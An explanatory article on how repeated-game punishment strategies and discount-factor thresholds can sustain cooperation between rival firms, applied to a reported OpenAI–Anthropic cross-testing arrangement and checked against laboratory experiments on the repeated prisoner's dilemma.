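# Sustaining cooperation among competing firms through repeated-game punishment strategies

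## Rival firms, shared safety tests and the repeated game

Competing firms sometimes cooperate in ways that a court could not fully enforce. Each firm keeps its part of the arrangement because it expects the others to stop keeping theirs if it does not. Economists analyse such arrangements as repeated games, using game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose), and call the threatened response a punishment strategy. The best-known applications concern prices and output. A newer one concerns artificial intelligence, where two developers that compete for the same customers could let each other examine their models for dangers.

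OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, discussed such an arrangement in 2026, a year after a first pilot. They came close to a deal, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. In September, Rai (2026) relayed the reported terms in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Each company would access the other's commercial models through an API, the interface that lets outside software use a model, and look for vulnerabilities and unexpected behaviour. Neither would keep the data it collected. Rai described the agreement as legally binding but still under negotiation.

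Direct testing of this kind is called cross-testing. The wider term, safety-testing collaboration, also covers sharing test methods and findings. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, expects cross-testing to improve the detection of dangerous behaviour and expose blind spots peculiar to one laboratory. But it would also leave a firm's testers less time for their own models. A thorough test may require more access than customers get, which could show the testers how their rival built its model. Embarrassing findings could also reach the press.

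A contract can deal with some of this, because a court can establish whether a firm opened its interface on the agreed date, and perhaps whether it deleted the data. Effort and candour are harder to prove. If a tester reports that it found nothing serious, a judge will struggle to tell whether it looked hard, and a lawsuit might expose the secrets the firms wanted to protect. So even a binding agreement probably depends a good deal on the parties' own interest in keeping it.

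### A single round

A firm breaches a joint commitment ("defects", in game theory) when it fails to do its part while the others do theirs. In cross-testing, a firm might run a token test in return for a thorough one, or give its rival access to a tamer version of its model than the one it sells.

The simplest model of this temptation is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Each of two players decides whether to cooperate, without knowing the other's choice. In one round, a player gets T if it alone breaches, R if both cooperate, P if neither does, and S if it alone cooperates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. For repeated play, theorists usually also require that 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other.

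In the running example, T = 10, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. The numbers can stand for millions of dollars per round of tests, but they are not estimates of what cross-testing is worth to any developer. Firm A's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Firm B cooperates | Firm B breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A cooperates | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| Firm A breaches | 10, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both firms test each other properly, each learns about flaws it had missed, for a net benefit of 6. If one firm tests carelessly while its partner tests carefully, the careless firm still gets the benefit, saves its engineers' time and ends up with 10, while its partner gets nothing for its effort. If neither tests carefully, each relies on its own testing, which is worth 2.

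Suppose firm A thinks firm B will cooperate with probability q. Cooperating is then worth 6q to A, and breaching is worth 10q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + 8q. A therefore gains 2 + 2q by breaching, which is positive for any q and grows the more A trusts B. B can make the same calculation, so both breach and each gets 2, though each would get 6 if both cooperated. This outcome is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning an outcome in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

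### What repetition changes

If the firms meet again, each can make its next move depend on the last one. Under permanent withdrawal, which game theorists call "grim trigger", a firm cooperates until any breach occurs and then never again. Against such a partner, a firm that breaches at once gets 10 in the first round and 2 in every later round, since neither side then tests properly. A firm that keeps cooperating gets 6 every round. Both totals are 12 after two rounds. After three, the cooperating firm has 18 and the breaching firm has 14, and the gap grows by 4 with each further round.

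A firm therefore gains from breach only if it expects the relationship to end soon or cares little about later income. Its discount factor is the weight it puts on the next round's payoff. Under permanent withdrawal, breach is profitable only when this factor is below (T − R)/(T − P), which is one half in the example.

The argument fails if the firms know which round is the last. If both know it is the tenth, neither can be punished later for a breach in that round, so both will breach. Good conduct in the ninth round then earns no reward, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, treat this as the classic example of how a fixed end prevents cooperation, but add that experiments and anecdotes suggest people often cooperate when the number of rounds is large.

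The threat of punishment must also be credible. Suppose a developer vowed to give its product away for a year if its rival broke their testing agreement. The vow might deter the rival, but after a breach, carrying it out would ruin the developer too, so the developer would have a strong reason to reconsider. Such a threat can still form part of a Nash equilibrium, because the developer never has to carry it out while both firms keep the agreement. Subgame-perfect equilibrium is stricter. It requires that no player can gain by departing from its strategy after any history of play, including histories that the strategies would never produce.

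Permanent withdrawal meets this standard if the firms care enough about the future. If neither has breached, each prefers 6 in every round to 10 once and 2 thereafter. After a breach, each expects the other to hold back for good, and a firm that resumed cooperation alone would get 0 instead of 2, so carrying out the threat is its best option. No harsher penalty is possible in this game, since a firm can always secure at least 2 by breaching.

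The idea goes back to Friedman (1971), *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* ("supergame" is an older word for a repeated game). As Fudenberg and Maskin summarise the result, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than some equilibrium of the single round, by switching permanently to that equilibrium after any deviation. Friedman explicitly claimed only that these strategies form a Nash equilibrium, but they are also subgame perfect. In a correction to the paper, Friedman (1973) conceded that one of its propositions was not true in general.

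That result belongs to a family called the folk theorem, so named because game theorists knew the original version before anyone published it. In the basic version, patient players can sustain any feasible outcome as a Nash equilibrium if each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version for subgame-perfect equilibrium when players discount the future. Their proof covers all two-player games, and games with more players that meet an extra condition.

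The theorem allows many equilibria. In the example, cooperation in every round is an equilibrium for patient firms, and so is cooperation in every second round, which gives an average payoff of 4. Never cooperating is also an equilibrium. The theorem shows which patterns the firms could sustain, but not which one they would settle into.

### AI safety as a collective action problem

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) applied this kind of reasoning to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The paper appears to be the first full statement of the idea for the industry, although it draws on an earlier model of an AI race by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. They argue that careful development takes time and money, so a company that spends less on safety can move up in the race, which gives its rivals a reason to cut their own spending. If all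 of them cut, each ends up in much the same position as before, with a riskier product. They call this a collective action problem because all would be better off if all cooperated, yet each believes that its interest lies in defecting.

In the paper, cooperation means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, which is a broader commitment than cross-testing. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), a companion to the paper, stresses that developers cooperate by taking precautions while continuing to compete in the market. Both works list five factors that make cooperation more likely, four of which correspond directly to payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

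| Factor | Equivalent in the game | Example from OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A stronger belief that the other will cooperate | Openness about the resources a company puts into safety |
| Shared upside | Higher R | Events at which fraud and risk staff from different companies exchange experience |
| Low exposure | Higher S | EU rules on lead-free solder, under which one maker's violation costs the others little |
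| Low advantage | Lower T | USB connectors, where a maker that departs from the standard loses compatibility |
| Shared downside | Lower P | The inspection body that the nuclear industry created after the Three Mile Island accident |

Askell and colleagues acknowledge limits to this case. It assumes that the company that arrives first gains at least a moderate advantage, but they cite research in which latecomers often do better. They also ask why drug companies, which value speed as well, do not race to the bottom on safety. Their most plausible answer is that regulation, liability and market pressure already make those companies bear more of the cost of failures. They leave open whether AI development is a collective action problem and, if so, how severe it is.

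Their payoff table describes a single round, and they expect this to make their analysis too pessimistic, since repeated problems are generally easier to solve. Repetition can also do harm. OpenAI warns of spirals in which one party loses trust and stops cooperating, which leads others to stop too. The threat of permanent withdrawal uses this same spiral as a deterrent, so a false alarm could do a lot of damage.

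### Stag hunts, cartels and contracts

Trust is first on the list of factors, yet in the single round above it made breach more attractive. Both can be true because a collective action problem, as Askell and colleagues define it, can be a stag hunt as well as a prisoner's dilemma. The stag hunt is named after hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. No firm gains by breaching alone in a stag hunt, but a firm may still breach because it fears the other will.

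Lowering T from 10 to 5 turns the running example into such a game. If a firm thinks the other will cooperate with probability q, cooperating is worth 6q and breaching is worth 2 + 3q, so it should cooperate if q is above two thirds. Heavy liability for unsafe models could lower T in this way, as could customers who avoid such models.

Repetition has a similar effect. Suppose T is again 10, each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, and each firm chooses once and for all between permanent withdrawal and constant breach. The table gives illustrative expected totals for a firm.

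| The firm's strategy | Other uses permanent withdrawal | Other always breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent withdrawal | 60 | 18 |
| Constant breach | 28 | 20 |

Each strategy is now the best reply to itself, as in a stag hunt. A firm does better with permanent withdrawal if it thinks there is more than about a 6 per cent chance that the other firm has adopted it too. The prisoner's dilemma is still the right place to begin because it is harder to solve. Askell and colleagues observe that every adjustment that solves it would also solve a stag hunt, though not every adjustment that solves a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma.

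The same calculation describes tacit price collusion. Two neighbouring petrol stations can keep their prices high at their customers' expense, without communicating, if each expects the other to match any cut. A price war hurts the firms but mostly benefits their customers, whereas a race to cut safety spending can hurt both the firms and the public. Rival developers can also announce a testing agreement openly, which a price cartel cannot safely do. But the law may not clearly distinguish the two kinds of agreement, and Felstead argues that the possibility of antitrust action may deter developers from working together on safety.

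A contract differs from both because it relies on an outsider: one party must prove the breach to a court, which then orders a remedy. A commitment backed by the threat of withdrawal requires only that the parties themselves can recognise a breach, and its sole penalty is the loss of future cooperation. The parties can use the two together. A contract might fix the terms of access, while the wish for another round of tests keeps the testers diligent.

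### Five premises

The argument that permanent withdrawal can hold rival firms to a joint commitment rests on five premises.

1. The other firms see a breach. They must be able to tell a careless test from an honest one that found nothing. Askell and colleagues point out that an unclear agreement may provide no "bright line" between keeping it and breaking it.

2. Withdrawal hurts the breacher. The firm must value continued cooperation above what it would have alone. A developer whose own testers are much better than its rival's may lose little when the rival stops testing.

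3. The injured firm would carry out the threat. Subgame perfection rules out a profitable change of mind by one firm acting alone, but the two could also agree to start afresh. In the example both would then go from 2 a round back to 6. Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, show that in many games this prospect strictly limits the cooperation that players can sustain.

4. The future weighs enough. Askell and colleagues note that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a single round, with less reason to cooperate.

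5. The same parties will still be there. A merger can replace the firm that made the commitment, and a newcomer may never have made it. Even within one firm, the people who understood the arrangement may leave.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold, so the sections below test each in turn, starting with the fourth, which we can quantify from the payoffs.

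## How likely the arrangement must be to continue

A firm considering a breach has to compare a gain in this round with losses in all later rounds. It can add these up using its discount factor, δ, which gives the next round's payoff a weight of δ, the one after that δ², and so on. If a firm expects the same payoff c in every round, its total is c(1 + δ + δ² + …), which equals c/(1 − δ). *Game Theory*, a set of lecture notes (Slantchev, 2004), gives a short proof. If z is the sum in brackets, then δz is the same sum without its first term, so z − δz = 1 and z = 1/(1 − δ). At δ = 0.9, a payoff of 6 in every round is worth 60.

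### Deriving the threshold

Suppose the other firm follows permanent withdrawal. A firm that cooperates for ever gets R in each round, or R/(1 − δ) in total. A firm that breaches now gets T once and P in every later round, or T + δP/(1 − δ) in total. The threat deters breach if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ, which is positive, gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Collecting the terms in δ on the left gives

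δ(T − P) ≥ T − R,

and dividing by T − P, which is also positive, gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The right-hand side is the threshold, δ*. In the running example it is (10 − 6)/(10 − 2), or 0.5.

Comparing gain and loss gives the same result. A breaching firm gains T − R = 4 at once and loses R − P = 4 in every later round. Those later losses are worth 4δ/(1 − δ) today, which is 1 at δ = 0.2, 4 at δ = 0.5 and 36 at δ = 0.9. A firm that waits until the tenth round to breach will face the same gain and the same losses then, so if breach is unprofitable now, it will also be unprofitable in the tenth round.

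This calculation assumes two firms, each of which sees a breach before the next round and then stops cooperating permanently. A third firm, slower detection or a shorter punishment would usually raise the threshold. If the firms knew which round was the last, no discount factor would be high enough to sustain cooperation.

Quite different settings give similar thresholds. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, considers two firms with equal costs that share a market at a high price. Either can take the whole profit for one period by slightly undercutting the other, after which a price war removes all profit. The threshold is again one half. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), an experiment on cooperation between people and a chatbot, used payoffs of 37, 30, 17 and 0 for T, R, P and S, which give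 a threshold of 7/20, or 0.35. Each game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing after every round, well above that threshold.

### Whether the firms would carry out the threat

When the inequality holds, the threat deters a firm, provided the firm believes it. The threat is credible because a firm that resumed cooperation alone after a breach would get S instead of P in that round. In the example, this lowers its payoff by 2, whatever its discount factor.

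Checking single departures like this one is enough, because a set of strategies is subgame perfect if no player can gain, after any history, by departing once and then returning to its strategy. Permanent withdrawal therefore passes the test after a breach at any discount factor, and before a breach when δ is at least δ*.

Whether a pair of strategies is subgame perfect can depend on their exact wording. Slantchev also examines a "naïve" version, in which a player withdraws only in response to the other side's breach. If firm B breaches, firm A withdraws in the next round, but B's strategy still requires B to cooperate in that round because A has done nothing wrong yet. B would get 0 by cooperating and 2 by withholding, so it will not follow its strategy, and the pair is not subgame perfect. Under permanent withdrawal, a breach by either firm ends the obligations of both. A testing agreement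 would probably need a similar rule that suspends both sides' duties after a breach.

In other games, the main obstacle is the punisher's reluctance to punish. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) works through a Samaritan's dilemma, in which a helper's only sanction is to refuse help. Refusing gives the helper 1 in every round, while relenting gives her 2 at once and nothing afterwards. She will keep refusing only if 1/(1 − δ) is at least 2, where δ is her discount factor, so δ must be at least one half. This condition sets the threshold for the whole arrangement. Punishment is easier to sustain in cross-testing if a firm saves its engineers' time when it stops testing an uncooperative rival.

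### How the payoffs move the threshold

T − P is the sum of the immediate gain and the loss per later round, so δ* is the gain divided by that sum. The table changes one payoff at a time in the running example. All the figures are illustrative.

| Change | Gain from breach (T − R) | Loss per later round (R − P) | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |
| T falls from 10 to 8 | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
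| T rises from 10 to 11 | 5 | 4 | 0.56 |
| R rises from 6 to 8 | 2 | 6 | 0.25 |
| P falls from 2 to 1 | 4 | 5 | 0.44 |
| P rises from 2 to 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.67 |
| S falls from 0 to −4 | 4 | 4 | 0.50 |

Raising R has the largest effect, because it reduces the gain from defecting and increases the loss from punishment. A small increase in R has the same effect as lowering both T and P by that amount. Firms that want a durable testing arrangement might therefore make the tests more useful to each other before seeking harsher penalties. The row for P = 4 is less encouraging, because a firm has less to lose from a rival's withdrawal as its own testing improves. Progress in internal safety work could therefore weaken the arrangement.

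The absolute size of the payoffs, whether thousands or billions, does not affect the threshold, provided that the payoffs stay the same from round to round. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) rescales them so that P becomes 0 and T becomes 1. In the running example, R becomes 0.5, and the condition is that the rescaled R and δ add up to at least 1.

S does not affect the threshold either, because δ* applies to a firm that is certain its partner will cooperate, and such a firm never expects to receive S. *Communication in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) contrasts δ* with a stricter threshold, for a player who thinks there is only an even chance that the other will cooperate. Cooperation that meets this stricter threshold is called "risk dominant". The stricter threshold is 1 − (R − P)/(T − S), which is 0.6 in the running example and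 rises to about 0.71 if S falls to −4. Low exposure (a higher S), which Askell and colleagues count among the factors that favour cooperation, therefore matters most at the start, when the firms have little reason yet to trust each other.

Murnighan and Roth (1983), in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, combined twelve sets of payoffs with three continuation probabilities and found that the effect of each on cooperation depended on the other. The formula suggests this would happen, because the same probability can be high enough to sustain cooperation under one set of payoffs but too low under another.

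### Unequal firms

Real firms will not have identical payoffs, so each has its own threshold for the discount factor. The arrangement holds only if every firm's discount factor is at least as high as its own threshold. When all firms have the same discount factor, the highest threshold determines whether the arrangement holds.

Suppose firm A has the payoffs of the running example, while firm B has better in-house testers, so that P is 4 for B. A's threshold is 0.5 and B's is 0.67. If both have a discount factor of 0.6, A would keep its commitment if its partner did the same, but B will breach. A can predict this, so it has no reason to start cooperating.

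Ivaldi and colleagues find the same pattern in pricing. If two firms with equal costs divide a market unequally, the smaller one has more to gain by undercutting and less to lose in a price war. A firm with market share s needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep cooperating, which is 0.7 for a firm with 30 per cent of the market. The researchers caution that unequal shares usually reflect underlying differences in cost or quality, which deserve more attention than the shares themselves.

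A firm whose threshold is already below 0.6 can sometimes help the other get below it too. Suppose A pays B 0.5 after every round in which both have tested properly. B's R rises to 6.5 and its threshold falls to 0.58, while A's R falls to 5.5 and its threshold rises to 0.56, so both are now below 0.6. A could share some of its test methods instead of paying cash, but a cash payment has the advantage that a court can easily establish whether A made it.

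### Impatience and the risk of ending

A firm can put a low weight on the next round for two reasons. It may prefer money now to money later, or it may doubt that there will be a next round. If the interest rate per round is r, a certain payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 1/(1 + r) today. If the arrangement lasts to the next round only with probability p, the payoff is worth p/(1 + r), so

δ = p/(1 + r).

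The critical continuation probability is therefore δ*(1 + r). With a threshold of 0.5 and interest of 2 per cent per round, it is 0.51. An arrangement with a constant continuation probability of p lasts 1/(1 − p) rounds on average, counting the present one, so a probability of 0.51 corresponds to about two rounds. With a threshold of 0.67 and the same interest rate, the average is a little over three rounds.

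Experimenters usually leave out interest and vary only the chance of another round. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), each game has a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after every later round, so δ is 0.8 from the fifth round on. Games last nine rounds on average. But interest also matters to firms. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two AI firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop, from pausing to full speed, and finds that a lower discount rate favours slowing down.

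The probability p combines several risks. Let m be the chance that a merger ends the arrangement before the next round, and let q now stand for the chance that it lapses because the people who ran it have left. If the two risks are independent,

p = (1 − m)(1 − q).

With illustrative values of m = 0.05, q = 0.20 and r = 0.02, p is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76, and δ is 0.76/1.02, or about 0.75. This is above both the first firm's threshold of 0.5 and the 0.67 threshold of the firm with the better testers. If the merger risk and interest rate stayed the same, q could rise to about 46 per cent before the first firm would breach, but only to about 28 per cent before the firm with the better testers would.

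Interest matters least in this example. Without it δ would be 0.76, without the merger risk 0.78, and without the staffing risk 0.93. The assumption of independence also matters little. Mergers often cause people to leave, so the two risks may well overlap. But p would be only 0.80 if every merger that ended the arrangement came with departures that would have ended it anyway, and 0.75 if the two never happened in the same round.

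The sums above leave out what firms earn after the arrangement ends, when each goes on relying on its own testing and gets P in every round. Counting this income changes the totals but not the threshold. A firm gets at least P whether or not it breaches and whether or not the arrangement survives, so P can be subtracted from every payoff. The firm then chooses between an extra T − P once and an extra R − P for as long as the arrangement lasts, and comparing the two gives the same formula as before.

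The formula assumes that the risks and the interest rate stay constant. *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2002) drops this assumption and finds that collusive prices and profits depend on both the level and the variability of the discount factor. The timing of a drop in δ also matters. Suppose merger talks cut δ to 0.4 for one round, after which it will be 0.9. Future cooperation is then worth 0.4 × 4/(1 − 0.9) = 16 more than a breakdown, so a gain of 4 does not justify a breach. If instead δ is 0.9 now but will be 0.4 from the next round on, the threat of permanent withdrawal will stop working in the next round, so a firm that breaches now loses no future cooperation.

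### What counts as a round

All these figures are per round, so they depend on how long a round lasts. A round ends when the firms can respond to each other's actions. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that firms that sell every day but can change their prices only once every few months have the same threshold as firms that compete only once every few months.

In safety testing, a round could be defined in several ways. Rai reported that the agreement OpenAI and Anthropic discussed would cover commercially available models. Each release would then give the other firm something new to test, so a round could run from one release to the next. API access would also allow continuous testing. But if the firms exchange findings only once a quarter, a quarter is probably the better unit, because until then neither has much evidence of the other's effort.

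Most risks that the arrangement will end grow with time, so δ falls as the interval between interactions lengthens. If δ is 0.75 for a given interval, it is about 0.87 for half that interval, 0.56 for double and 0.42 for triple. With a threshold of 0.5, firms could just sustain cooperation if the interval doubled, but not if it tripled. Ivaldi and colleagues express the same point as a higher threshold. If firms interact only every k periods, the discount factor per period must be at least the k-th root of one half, which is 0.84 for k = 4.

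Making exchanges larger does not compensate for making them rarer. An exchange four times as big multiplies every payoff by four, which does not change the threshold for cooperation, while the longer wait between exchanges lowers δ. Cooperation is therefore easier to sustain with frequent small exchanges than with rare large ones. Governments have used this principle to make collusion harder. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the American government's bulk purchases of vaccines, which make each contract more valuable to the bidders and delay any retaliation against one that undercuts the rest.

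Firms can usefully divide their tests only so far. Suppose each honest test has a fixed preparation cost of 0.25. The threshold is then 0.53 for a full-sized test but 0.63 for one a quarter of the size, because the fixed cost takes a larger share of the benefit. Each test also carries some risks that do not depend on the time between tests. If every exchange has a 10 per cent chance of causing a quarrel that ends the arrangement, δ cannot rise above 0.9 however short the rounds are.

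Small exchanges may be most useful at the beginning. Andreoni and Samuelson (2006) cite several theoretical models in which relationships do best by starting small. Two developers could begin with one narrow class of dangers and add deeper access later, so neither would risk much while learning how the other behaves.

### What the threshold leaves open

Permanent withdrawal is an equilibrium when the discount factor is above δ*, but firms may still not choose it, because never cooperating is also an equilibrium at every discount factor. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Discounted Repeated Games*, state that repeating an equilibrium of the single round is always subgame perfect. Raising δ from 0.6 to 0.99 therefore makes the cooperative equilibrium more valuable without removing the non-cooperative one.

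A discount factor below δ* rules out full cooperation by both firms in every round, since no punishment in this game is harsher than permanent withdrawal, but it can still allow more limited cooperation. For example, the firms could take turns, with A testing B's model properly in one round and B testing A's in the next. A firm whose turn it is to test gets 0 now and 10 in the next round, and if it refuses it gets 2 in every round from then on. It prefers to do its part if 10δ is at least 2 + 2δ, which means δ must be at least 0.25. Taking turns yields an average of about 5 a round instead of 6, but less patient firms can sustain it. Firms that can vary their effort might also sustain less thorough testing. Ivaldi and colleagues note that the sharp line between full collusion and none appears only in their simplest model, and that firms of intermediate patience can usually sustain some intermediate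 price.

The threshold is more informative about where full cooperation will fail than about where it will succeed. In *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette found that when cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it declined as subjects gained experience and settled at a low level. They concluded that cooperation can arise with experience only if it is a possible equilibrium.

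## Do people and AI agents cooperate above the threshold?

A repeated game in the laboratory has to be able to continue after any round, but the session must end the same day. Experimenters therefore end each game at random. After every round, they roll a die or have a computer draw a number, and the game continues with a fixed probability that all the players know. Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced this method in 1978. Since the games involve no interest, the probability of another round is the players' discount factor, δ.

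Early experiments gave only weak evidence that people cooperate more when another round is more likely. In Roth and Murnighan's experiment, 19 per cent of subjects cooperated in the opening round when the chance of another round was about 10 per cent, and 36 per cent did when it was about 90 per cent. In their 1983 experiment, cooperation did not rise steadily with that chance. But the subjects played against the experimenter, and their pay was not proportional to their points.

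### Random endings and fixed endings

A higher chance of continuing also makes games longer on average, so people might cooperate more simply because they expect more rounds. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó (2005) separated the two explanations with 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die in public after each round, and the chance of another round was zero, one half or three quarters. In the other half, the students knew that each game would last exactly one, two or four rounds, the average lengths of the random games. No two students met in more than one game.

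The table gives the percentage of students who cooperated, leaving out the first three games under each rule, when they were still learning.

| Ending | First round | Fourth round |
|---|---|---|
| Single round | 9–10 | – |
| Random, two rounds on average | 31 | 13 |
| Fixed at two rounds | 13 | – |
| Random, four rounds on average | 46 | 35 |
| Fixed at four rounds | 35 | 11 |

From the first round on, students cooperated more in games with random endings than in games of fixed length, although the expected number of rounds was the same. In the last round of the fixed games, cooperation fell to about the level of a game played once. Both results fit the theory. However, a third of the students still cooperated in the first round of a fixed four-round game, where the theory predicts no cooperation at all.

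Dal Bó also tested whether small changes in the payoffs affect cooperation when they move the threshold past δ. T was 100 and S was 10 throughout. With R = 65 and P = 35, δ* is 0.54, and with R = 75 and P = 45 it is 0.45. A continuation probability of one half lies between these thresholds. Both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set of payoffs and in 19 per cent with the second. The second set produced no extra cooperation in single-round games, so a more cooperative group of students does not explain the difference. But 19 per cent is still low for a game in which full cooperation was an equilibrium.

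### Cooperating with a partner who may not

Students may hesitate to cooperate above δ* because they are unsure what their partner will do. The stricter threshold, above which cooperation is risk dominant, takes this doubt into account. Its derivation assumes that the partner is equally likely to use either of two strategies, breaching in every round or permanent withdrawal, and that the player must choose between the same two. The table shows what each choice is worth.

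| The player's strategy | Partner uses permanent withdrawal | Partner always breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent withdrawal | R/(1 − δ) | S + δP/(1 − δ) |
| Constant breach | T + δP/(1 − δ) | P/(1 − δ) |

With even odds, permanent withdrawal is the better bet if its row has the larger sum. The term δP/(1 − δ) appears in both rows and cancels, which leaves

R/(1 − δ) + S ≥ T + P/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

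R − P ≥ (1 − δ)(T − S),

and therefore

δ ≥ (T + P − R − S)/(T − S).

In the running example this is (10 + 2 − 6 − 0)/10, or 0.6. The numerator is the sum of two temptations. T − R is what a firm gains by breaching when its partner cooperates, and P − S is what it saves by breaching when its partner does not. Of the two, only T − R counts towards δ*.

The same comparison works for any belief, not just even odds. In the running example with δ = 0.75, about the value that the illustrative merger and staffing risks produced, permanent withdrawal is the better bet if the firm sees at least a 20 per cent chance that its partner has adopted it too. At δ = 0.55, the chance must be at least 69 per cent. Both values of δ are above the threshold δ*, but the second firm needs a good deal of trust in its partner before it should cooperate.

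### What students learn from experience

Dal Bó and Fréchette designed an experiment to distinguish the two conditions. They recruited 266 students at New York University, who earned about $26 on average. T, P and S were fixed at 50, 25 and 12. R was 32, 40 or 48, and the chance of another round was one half or three quarters. Each student played between 23 and 77 games, all with the same payoffs and the same chance of another round, and was randomly paired again for each game. The last two columns give the percentage who cooperated in the opening round.

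| R | δ | δ* | Stricter threshold | First game | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 34 | 10 |
| 32 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 34 | 26 |
| 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 54 | 19 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 37 | 61 |
| 48 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 57 | 39 |
| 48 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.39 | 57 | 85 |

In their first game, students paid little attention to the chance of another round. With R = 40, fewer of them cooperated when that chance was higher. Cooperation rates diverged as students gained experience. Where δ was below δ*, cooperation in the opening round fell from 29 per cent in the earliest games to under 6 per cent after about 110 rounds of play. It fell from 31 to 22 per cent where δ lay between the two thresholds, and rose from 47 to 71 per cent where δ exceeded both.

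Clearing the stricter threshold did not guarantee cooperation either. In three of the nine sessions that cleared it, students cooperated less in the last game than in the first. The combination of R = 48 and δ = 0.75 was the only one in which every session reached a high level of cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette also fitted a model of how students learn and used it to simulate much longer sessions. In the simulations with R = 48, cooperation approached 100 per cent at δ = 0.75 but stayed around 40 per cent at δ = 0.5, although both values of δ are above both thresholds.

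Luck also had some influence. Students were more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner had done so, even though they would probably face someone else next. In most treatments, they were also more likely to open by cooperating if their previous game had been long. They appear to have been updating how much they expected to gain from trying to cooperate. Two groups that start with similar beliefs near the break-even point could therefore end up cooperating at very different rates.

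### Why the stricter condition predicts better

*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey by Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016, published in a journal in 2018), pools data from 15 papers, so its findings are less likely to be flukes than those of one experiment with students from one university. The data cover 157,170 choices by 2,415 subjects under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. About three quarters of the subjects come from papers that Dal Bó, Fréchette, or both co-wrote, but the main results also hold in the other researchers' data.

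The pooled data help explain the weak early findings. The two economists used them to estimate what Roth and Murnighan would have seen if their subjects had played more than one game. Raising the chance of another round from about 10 to 90 per cent increases first-round cooperation by some 13 percentage points in the first game and by 61 points by the fifteenth.

By the seventh game, 14 per cent of subjects cooperated in the first round when full cooperation could not be an equilibrium, and 49 per cent did when it could. Dividing the data by the stricter threshold instead gives 16 and 56 per cent. This gap is only slightly wider, so the two thresholds perform about equally well as cut-offs. The stricter one has a clearer advantage in explaining the differences among games in which cooperation is an equilibrium.

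Its advantage comes from including S, the payoff from cooperating alone, which δ* leaves out. The survey finds that people cooperate less when S is lower. In *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011) listed properties that a rule for choosing among equilibria should have and showed that only one rule has them all. That rule gives a critical discount factor higher than δ*, and they report that it predicted behaviour well in their own experiment.

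One of their treatments, rescaled to the units of the running example, keeps T, R and P at 10, 6 and 2 but lowers S to −30. The chance of another round was 0.75, above the δ* of 0.5, so the standard theory still allows full cooperation. But 0.75 is below the stricter threshold of 0.9, and very few subjects cooperated.

A similar contrast appears among games that clear both thresholds. Two of the pooled treatments had the same 0.875 chance of another round and similar values of δ*, 0.25 and 0.33, but their stricter thresholds were 0.4 and 0.8. In the first round of the seventh game, 86 per cent of subjects cooperated in the treatment with the 0.4 threshold, compared with about a third in the other.

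Cooperation depends more on how far the discount factor exceeds the stricter threshold than on whether it exceeds it at all. In the survey, cooperation is high only when conditions are so favourable that cooperating is worthwhile even for a player with little confidence in the partner. On this evidence, firms with a discount factor of 0.62 and a stricter threshold of 0.6 would be unlikely to sustain high cooperation.

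The standard threshold, δ*, still adds some information. In Dal Bó's two games, the stricter threshold is two thirds for both sets of payoffs, so it cannot explain why students cooperated with each other more often under one of them, a difference that does follow δ*. For a testing agreement, it is probably best to apply the standard threshold first and the stricter one second. If δ is below δ*, full cooperation should fail even between firms that trust each other, and if δ is only a little above it, cooperation depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

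### The strategies people use

The threshold is calculated by assuming that players permanently stop cooperating after a breach, but people could sustain cooperation in other ways. Their moves reveal only part of their strategy. If two players cooperate throughout, each might be ready to respond to a breach by withdrawing for good, retaliating once, or doing nothing. Researchers therefore estimate which mix of strategies would make the observed moves most likely, allowing for occasional mistakes. In some experiments, they have instead asked subjects to write down a complete plan.

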